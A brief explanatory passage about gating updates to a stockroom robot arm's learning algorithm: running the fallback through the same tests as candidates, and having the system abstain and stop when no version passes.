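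The engineers can run the fallback through the same gate as each candidate, which doubles the number of rollouts but keeps the fallback's test results current. Sometimes neither version will pass. *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings* (2020) allows for this by letting a system abstain from making predictions, which for the stockroom arm means stopping. Abstaining is the safest choice when conditions have changed so much that no candidate performs acceptably.
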